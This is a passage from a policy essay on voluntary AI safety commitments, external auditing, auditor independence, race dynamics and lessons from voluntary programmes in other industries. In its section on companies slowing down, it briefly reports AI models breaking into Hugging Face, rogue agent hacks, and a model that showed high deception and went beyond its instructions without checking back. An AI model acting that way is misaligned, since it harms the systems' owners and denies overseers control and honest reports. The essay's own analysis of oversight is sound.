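They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In their view, AAL-1 audits already exist. One early example is the research nonprofit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

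Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest grades several million dollars a year. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of that, so a large developer can't easily claim that it can't afford an audit. Qualified people are harder to find than the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

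### The trouble with choosing your own auditor

An auditor who delivers bad news may lose the client. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor also wants next year's contract. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

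Auditors that take no money from developers have a milder version of the same problem, because they need the company's goodwill to see its next model. They may also worry that the company will sue if a critical report hurts its share price.

As in finance, auditors can disclose their financial ties, avoid selling consulting services to the companies they audit, and wait a while before moving to or from a client. These rules are harder to apply in AI because many experts used to work for frontier developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

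A more radical solution is to have someone else pay the auditors, such as insurers, large customers, or a fund that a regulator runs with money from the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories could reportedly buy an audit for as little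 as $200, while doing the work properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In 2009 and 2010 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of these under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

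- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where or when.
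- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got about $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran surprise back-checks on factories under the old rules, and found that many of the auditors' readings were false. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit, but in the back-checks, 59 percent were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

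The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. The researchers got similar results when they compared the same audit firms' reports under both sets of rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the average fee rose by only about $420 per audit, while doing the work properly cost about $520 more than the usual practice.

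Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The average improvement was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

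Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depended on one another. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can take the money without reporting more accurately. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business, even with some back-checks. After the reform, auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

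### How far the result carries over to AI

The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on certification and rotation to fix it, because the state already had both when its auditors were making up numbers.

In a similar system for AI, developers might pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body would assign each one an auditor from an approved list. A second team would then repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the auditor's tests. Repeating tests would in one way be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change between the two visits. A developer can save an exact copy of a model for both teams to test.

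Much of an AI audit depends on judgment rather than measurement, however. Two honest auditors who interview the same employees may disagree about whether managers rush safety testing, and no instrument can settle the matter. A back-check would also require giving a second team access to the company's secrets. Random assignment is harder too. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but only a few organizations can currently audit a frontier developer, so the developer could probably guess which would come next.

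The reduction in pollution is the finding that applies least well to AI companies. Factories cleaned up after honest reports because they expected penalties from the regulator, and the accord has none. Better-paid and better-supervised auditors might give an AI company's board a more accurate picture of the company's risks without changing what the company does.

### Private checkers under public supervision

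Governments can also supervise the people who do the checking. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one such system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Legislators would decide what result they want, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the goal. The government would check their results and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

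This arrangement is attractive because officials only have to specify how safe a frontier model should be and tell whether it is that safe, without knowing how to make it so. A private regulator can also pay higher salaries than a government office and change its rules faster than a legislature can.

State legislators have proposed a voluntary version that relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state approves to certify AI developers or their products. A prominent example is California's Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would approve these organizations and could withdraw approval. Developers wouldn't need a certificate, but those that had one would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

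That protection gives developers a reason to take part without a mandate, which makes the bill easier to pass. But people injured by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation. Thorough checks should reduce the number of injuries, while shallow ones would give the company legal protection in return for little scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues warn against that outcome, and think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best available safeguards couldn't have prevented.

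### Would the checkers compete to be lenient?

Critics of both designs worry that companies will choose the most lenient checker. A strict one would lose business, and others would become more lenient to avoid the same loss. Gujarat's auditors competed in this way until the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. The legal protection in the California bill could make the problem worse, because a certificate from a lenient body would count as much in court as one from a strict body.

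Supporters answer that a private regulator that loses its license loses all its clients, so leniency is profitable only if the government fails to notice it. In a related argument, an auditor writes in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from careless ones that undercut them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. This new body could have a second team repeat an audit, and could withdraw the credentials of firms that do poor work.

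The Gujarat results support this answer up to a point, since the same audit firms became much more honest once someone checked their work. But the state had long been able to ban dishonest auditors, and that power alone had not stopped the cheating. Supervisors have to check for themselves, which in Gujarat they could do by measuring a chimney's emissions. With frontier AI, the worst outcomes are catastrophes that may never have happened before. A lenient private regulator could go for years without one, and its record would look as good as a strict regulator's. Officials would therefore have to judge the quality of each regulator's checks, which requires much of the expertise that regulatory markets were supposed to save them from needing.

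Competition among auditors is safer when their customers want accurate answers. A developer that wants to launch next month has a reason to hire a lenient auditor. If an insurer would have to pay for an accident, it has a reason to hire a strict one. But insurers may not want to cover AI, since some are already trying to exclude harm from AI from their policies.

### The auditors due under the accord

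The six signatories of the accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so almost anyone could qualify. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from a rule favoring accredited firms like hers, but she is right about the gaps.

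The candidates fall roughly into two groups. Accounting and security-assessment firms know how to examine a company's controls and records, while specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test what a model can do. Desai argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise, and the simplest arrangement may be for one firm to lead and hire the other. On a smaller scale, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company have already combined a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, which they repeat every quarter. That service covers particular products, whereas the accord concerns a developer's controls as a whole.

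The accord requires the auditor to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, which makes the company's own intentions the standard. The minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January, so a company could hire its auditor a month before the standard is finished. This does little harm if the auditor waits for the standard and is free to call it too weak, but it matters more if the contract has already fixed a narrow scope.

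An auditor could also use existing standards, such as the company's published safety framework, which California requires large developers to follow. The EU's code of practice goes further, as companies that sign it are expected to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues were writing, so the accord's promise may be a bigger change for Meta than for OpenAI, which has signed the code.

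An AAL-1 audit of a single model can't show that a company's controls work, because that claim covers the whole company. To support it, an auditor would need at least the months of work and the access to internal records that AAL-2 requires. A company that announces a clean result in February will therefore probably have paid for an AAL-1 audit, the lowest level.

The audit results go to a committee of independent directors, and the company doesn't have to show them to the public or to CAISI, the government's testing center. Directors can make managers fix a problem, which outsiders can't, but they also answer to shareholders who may want the model released on time. A large developer's transparency reports in California may reveal a little more, and the state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would cover any audit summary the company publishes.

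The commitments that the White House published on 3 December, as Stan lists them, don't name any auditors. When a company announces its auditor, it could also publish the assurance grade and the share of the auditor's income that it provides. Neither would reveal a trade secret, and without them readers can tell little from the auditor's name about how much to trust the result.

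## Why companies comply when nobody can make them

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, and the accord has no penalty for a company that doesn't. A company may still keep a promise like this if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. It complies when:

> C ≤ (p × F) + R + B + V

- C is the cost of complying, such as staff, computing power and sales lost during a delay, minus whatever the company saves by avoiding accidents.
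- p × F is the expected penalty, the chance that officials detect a breach times the fine.
- R is the expected loss of reputation and custom from not complying. It depends on how likely outsiders are to find out, and on how many customers, employees and investors would then leave.
- B is the value of any benefits that only participants get.
- V is the value of making binding law less likely. It equals the reduction in the chance of a law that the company's compliance brings about, times the extra cost of living under that law.

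Suppose a developer must choose between waiting a month for an audit and launching now without one. All the numbers here are invented:

| Term | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | A month's delay and the auditor's fee | $100 million |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | 50% chance of detection, no fine | $0 |
| Reputation and custom (R) | 10% chance of a $250 million loss | $25 million |
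| Benefits of taking part (B) | Early warnings about software flaws | $15 million |
| Making law less likely (V) | 5 percentage points off the chance of a $2 billion law | $100 million |

The right-hand side comes to $140 million, so the company waits. It would still wait if either the reputation term or the benefits fell to zero, but without the threat of a law, the total would drop to $40 million and the company would launch.

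If Congress loses interest and complying lowers the chance of a law by only one percentage point, the total falls to $60 million. A fine of $80 million with a 50 percent chance of detection would close the gap. Publicity could also close it, because the reputation term would grow to $100 million if the chance that customers find out rose from 10 to 40 percent. Disclosure can therefore matter even when nobody can impose a fine.

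### What a government can offer or threaten

Governments can give companies a reason to comply without passing a safety law, for example by buying AI only from those that meet certain standards. In March 2026 Governor Newsom gave two California departments 120 days to recommend certifications for companies selling AI to the state, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order applies to vendors anywhere in the country, but lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. Developers that sell little to California can also ignore it.

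Government buyers may also want things unrelated to safety. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. Newsom's order lets the state's chief information security officer bypass such federal labels. A company that limits how its model is used can therefore lose one government customer without losing another.

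Early information is another incentive. In a June 2026 order, President Trump told agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. A member that learns of a flaw before attackers do can protect itself sooner. The government could in principle withhold these warnings from companies that don't take part, but it may not want to, because that would also expose their customers.

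Companies may hesitate to share information if sharing it could get them sued. Ropes & Gray note that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect clearinghouse members from some liability and antitrust claims, but that a court could still order them to hand over what they shared. The protection covers sharing information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model had injured someone. California's Senate Bill 813 would give developers with a safety certificate some protection against injury claims.

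Praise is an even easier incentive for a government to offer. Basu reported that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the signing. None of them had yet hired an auditor under the accord. A company has less reason to finish the work once it has been praised. Trump could instead have waited until January and praised only the companies that had met the first deadlines.

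Public blame can eventually have legal consequences. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with broad participation may become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. A developer that stayed out could then have trouble defending itself in a negligence case.

The last incentive is the threat of binding law if voluntary compliance fails. The accord mentions future laws vaguely, which makes for a weak threat. Trump's administration has also told agencies to challenge state AI laws and proposed a single national standard. If a weak national standard replaced the state laws, companies would have less to fear from the states. But the government took Fable 5 off the market in June without any new law, so developers can't be sure federal officials will leave them alone.

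### How the threat of a law shapes a promise

Economists worked out how such threats operate by studying pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models bargaining between a regulator and a polluter when a legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. An agreement can suit both sides because it gives the company more freedom in how it meets a target, which can lower the cost (Segerson and Miceli, 1997, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*).

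In a simplified example, a law would cost a company $2 billion and has a 10 percent chance of passing if there is no agreement. Without an agreement, the company's expected loss is $200 million, so it accepts any agreement that costs less. If the chance of a law falls to 1 percent, it accepts only agreements that cost less than $20 million. If there is no chance of a law, it accepts an agreement only if the government pays it to.

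When the threat of legislation loses credibility, the regulator's position weakens too, because without an agreement it has only a very small chance of getting a law. The two sides may still sign an agreement, but it will require less of the company.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that act before anyone bargains with them. Campaigning for a law takes the public time and money, and companies try to do just enough voluntarily to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and winning it would cost $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide $70 million of the benefit, the law would add only $30 million, which no longer justifies a campaign. If campaigning becomes harder and costs $90 million, companies need to provide only $10 million.

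This model also predicts that companies will cut back when the threat fades. But in this model the threat depends on how easily people can organize, so public worry about AI does little unless people can turn it into votes or lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced their toxic releases when membership in conservation groups grew, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This measure is indirect because people who join such groups may also stop buying from polluters.

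Companies can also reduce the threat of a law by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) presents a model in which the chance of a law isn't fixed in advance. In the earlier example, the developer spent $100 million on compliance partly to lower that chance by five percentage points. If $20 million of lobbying would lower it as much, a company that cared only about profit would lobby and skip the audit.

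It is therefore hard to tell from a signed agreement whether the threat behind it was strong. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. These governments then offer modest technical help and good publicity, which is close to what Washington offers AI developers. The accord resembles this kind of agreement more than a bargain struck under a serious threat, although the December deadlines make it somewhat stronger.

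These models assume that companies dislike regulation. A developer that already takes expensive precautions may want a law that makes its rivals take them too, and for that developer V could be negative.

### The problem of the rival who doesn't wait

So far the developer has made its choice alone. In practice, waiting costs more when a rival launches in the meantime. In this table two companies choose between a month of extra testing and an immediate launch, and higher invented scores mean a better result for the company:

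| | B tests for a month | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for a month | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A launches now | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B tests, company A gets 4 points by launching early and 3 by testing. If B launches early, A gets 2 by launching early and 1 by testing. A gains one point by launching early in either case, and so does B, so both launch early and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. An expected penalty of more than one point for launching early would make testing the better choice for both.

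The table also shows how a single non-signatory can undo an agreement. If B refuses to sign and launches, A gets only 1 by keeping its promise and does better by breaking it. With more companies, the first one to break its promise also adds to the pressure on the rest. OpenAI's safety framework already allows for this in its clause about less careful rivals.

The damage a company outside the accord does depends on how good its models are. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but they would put pressure on the six signatories only if customers saw their models as real alternatives. A Chinese developer with a model close to the frontier could do the same.

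Some agreements survive free riders, companies that benefit without sharing the cost. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modeled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target. They found that some companies have a reason to take part even if others free ride.

Suppose meeting the target costs $60 million in total, and each company would pay a $16 million tax if the target were missed. Four companies can meet it for $15 million each, less than the tax. If one leaves, the other three would have to pay $20 million each, so they give up and everyone pays the tax. Each of the four therefore stays in, even though the rest of the industry pays nothing.

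This result carries over poorly to AI. Factories can make up for another factory's emissions by cutting their own further, but careful developers can't cancel out the danger of another company's model. The result also depends on a threat that covers the whole industry, and the accord includes no threat at all.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

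The model also includes a parameter for how much a team minds losing, called enmity (e). It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, the calculation is short. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it wins one time in n. Each team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

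> (ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety falls with more rivals or more enmity, and rises when skill varies more between teams, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
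|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, companies take more risks with safety when they know where they stand relative to their rivals. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while one with a big lead can be careful without losing it. Without any information, nobody knows when cutting corners would change who wins.

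The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real companies. The model also describes a single race that one team wins outright, whereas AI developers have so far released one system after another and stayed fairly close together. It is still a useful reason to reduce hostility between developers, for instance through joint projects, even when nobody can reduce their number.

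### What verification changes

In the race model, information about skill raises the risk, but information about safety can lower it, because a company can then promise to wait for as long as its rival waits.

Suppose the two companies in the payoff table face the same choice at every launch, and each tests until it catches the other cheating, then always launches early. A company that cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point at every later launch (2 instead of 3). If the companies care only about their total score, they do at least as well by staying honest when the chance of another launch after each one is at least 50 percent. If a company can cheat at two launches before it is caught, that chance has to be at least 71 percent. If nobody can ever detect cheating, a company always scores higher by cheating.

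Fast, reliable checks on compliance make cooperation easier, but only while the companies expect to keep competing. They help little if one launch could settle the race, because the loser would have no later chance to respond.

An inspector who confirms that a company has finished its tests may also learn how capable its model is. Sharing that with rivals could speed up the race, so the inspector could tell them only whether the company kept its promise. The companies would also need to know that their agreement was legal, since antitrust law limits how far competitors can coordinate.

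Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, likewise told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Companies that slowed down without an order

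In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times made sacrifices for safety that nobody had demanded, which suggests that profit and the threat of law don't fully explain how companies behave.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

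OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened safeguards. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have them. This case is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown and California law requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

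When OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Reputation could explain much of this. Both companies had just suffered embarrassing incidents and were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Many of their employees had signed the July letter asking for help with a slowdown, and a company that ignored them might have lost staff it could not easily replace. Nolan described the two as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Because both paused within a few weeks of each other, neither gave the other much of a lead.

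But almost any decision can be explained by reputation after the fact, since outsiders cannot measure how much a company expected its reputation to gain. A better test would be whether either company pauses again when the public has lost interest and a rival is about to overtake it.

Two of Anthropic's decisions are harder to explain by a sudden need for good publicity. It began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before it reported the incidents. That may still have been self-interest, because better security also protects the company's own models. Its refusal to support certain military and surveillance uses is stronger evidence against self-interest, because it angered a powerful customer that then punished the company. Still, the refusal may have pleased employees and other customers.

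Some owners may accept lower profits for the public's benefit. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, thought this was possible in private companies with only a few owners. It is less likely once a company sells shares to investors who want a return. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", but in the meantime the company has reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also expect a return.

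## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

The oldest voluntary commitments on AI date from July 2023, and nobody has measured whether they changed what companies do. Other industries have made similar promises for decades, and economists have compared companies that signed up to some of them with companies that didn't. The table sets out five American cases. The first two programmes were purely voluntary. In the other three, companies or laboratories policed themselves alongside binding rules.

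| Program | What it asked | Who checked | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, chemicals, from 1989 | Follow six codes of practice, with targets of the company's own choosing | The company itself, until 2005 | Expulsion from the trade association, in theory |
| 33/50, toxic emissions, 1991–1995 | Pledge to cut emissions of 17 chemicals | Anyone, using emissions reports that the law requires | Nothing |
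| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Run plants to the industry's own standards | The institute | A bad assessment, and in rare cases a visit from the regulator |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Contain risky experiments | The laboratory's own safety committee | A federal grant; nothing for a private company |
| Delegated aircraft certification | Meet federal safety rules | The manufacturer's staff, on the regulator's behalf | Refusal of the certificate, or grounding |

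### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Except near the plants, people didn't distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

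The codes listed more than 100 practices but did not require companies to achieve any particular results. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. As King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

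King and Lenox could measure the results because a federal law makes factories report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they belong to any program. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

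Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and afterward they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, but non-members improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox also compared the same companies before and after they joined or left. Membership made no statistically significant difference in that test, though few companies changed status, so the test rested on little data. The study therefore offers stronger evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm.

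A comparison like this is difficult because companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if the companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, and better if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined for the credit.

To separate the program's effect from differences between the plants that joined and those that didn't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version of their study gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company as a whole. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing there has changed. The estimate would be biased if lessons from New Jersey also helped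 Dow clean up in Louisiana, but that bias would make the program look more effective than it was.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions. King and Lenox suggest that membership made good and bad companies look alike, and that a dirty company could use it as protection against criticism and lawsuits, which left it with less reason to improve once outsiders stopped pressing.

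The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found much more encouraging results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 accidents. Both methods found a benefit, though its size is uncertain.

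One possible explanation is that an accident can destroy the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Companies would then have used the program's advice where it served their interests. If so, voluntary commitments should work better at getting an AI developer to guard its model weights, which are valuable to it, than at getting it to protect other people from its models.

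The industry changed the program after the early criticism. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 it made independent certification mandatory for all members, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The pollution results are from the version before that requirement, which is the version most similar to the White House commitments of 2023.

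### The 33/50 program

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its first voluntary program, the 33/50 Program, in 1991. It aimed to cut industry's releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies that joined chose their own targets and received certificates and good publicity. They faced no penalty for missing a target or dropping out.

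According to EPA's final record of the program (1999), industry as a whole reached the 50 percent goal a year early. The 1,294 companies that joined cut their releases by 64 percent between 1988 and 1995, while companies that didn't join cut theirs by 40 percent. However, 186 companies missed their pledges, and another 515 had made pledges that EPA couldn't measure against the 1988 level.

The gap between 64 and 40 percent looks like the effect of joining. But EPA only started inviting companies in March 1991, so the first two years of cuts had nothing to do with the program. Splitting EPA's totals at 1990 gives a different picture:

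| Average cut per year | Companies that joined | Companies that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the program | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 1990–1995, during the program | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The companies that later joined the programme were already cutting emissions three times as fast as non-members before they were asked to. Both groups then sped up, and non-members sped up slightly more. Companies that are already improving have the most to gain from a programme that certifies improvement. Because of this selection problem, simply comparing members with non-members overstates the programme's effect. Comparing how much each group sped up is also rough, since the programme may also have pushed non-members to do more, and other laws affected the two groups differently.

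Economists have argued about 33/50 for years, mainly over how to correct for the kinds of companies that joined. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that, even after this correction, the program significantly reduced releases. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) looked at 19 groups of industries over the program's full life and attributed the decline to an independent trend.

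Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) then made a narrower comparison, among 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Facilities that had also made a commitment of their own did no better than those that had not. But *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, which also tracked individual facilities, found that those taking part cut releases significantly faster. The comparison groups probably explain some of the disagreement, because the second study also included facilities of companies that had never joined.

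Another difficulty is that the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was forcing industry to give up some of the same chemicals because they destroy the ozone layer. Releases of one of these chemicals fell by 88 percent. Resources (2007), an environmental policy magazine, described a study that left out two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that companies in the program ended up with higher emissions. EPA points out that releases of the remaining chemicals still fell by half between 1988 and 1995, but that period includes the two years before the program began.

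Companies in the program may also have faced more pressure than it seemed. In their review of the research, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) noted that companies that inspectors had visited beforehand were more likely to join and to cut emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators scrutinized participants less closely afterward, and that companies joined partly because they expected this.

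Griffiths and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ohio. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its biggest polluters to join a voluntary program, and 44 accepted. Air emissions fell significantly after companies received the invitation, whether or not they joined. An official letter telling a company that it is among the worst polluters in the state may therefore cause some of the reductions usually credited to the company's voluntary promise.

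### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to set standards and assess one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees describes safety before the accident as appalling and presents INPO as a powerful force in changing it.

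His title explains why the operators cared about each other's plants. The public didn't distinguish between utilities any more than between chemical companies, so an accident anywhere could turn voters and regulators against every reactor in the country. A well-run utility could lose billions of dollars of investment because of an accident at a badly run one in another state, so it had a financial reason to monitor the others and press the careless ones to improve. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so an operator that taught another how to avoid accidents didn't lose customers to it.

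The chemical companies had a shared reputation too, and it wasn't enough. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally kept its assessments from the agency and had shared only two by the time King and Lenox were writing. The agency then made its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Two disclosures in about twenty years were apparently enough to make the threat believable.

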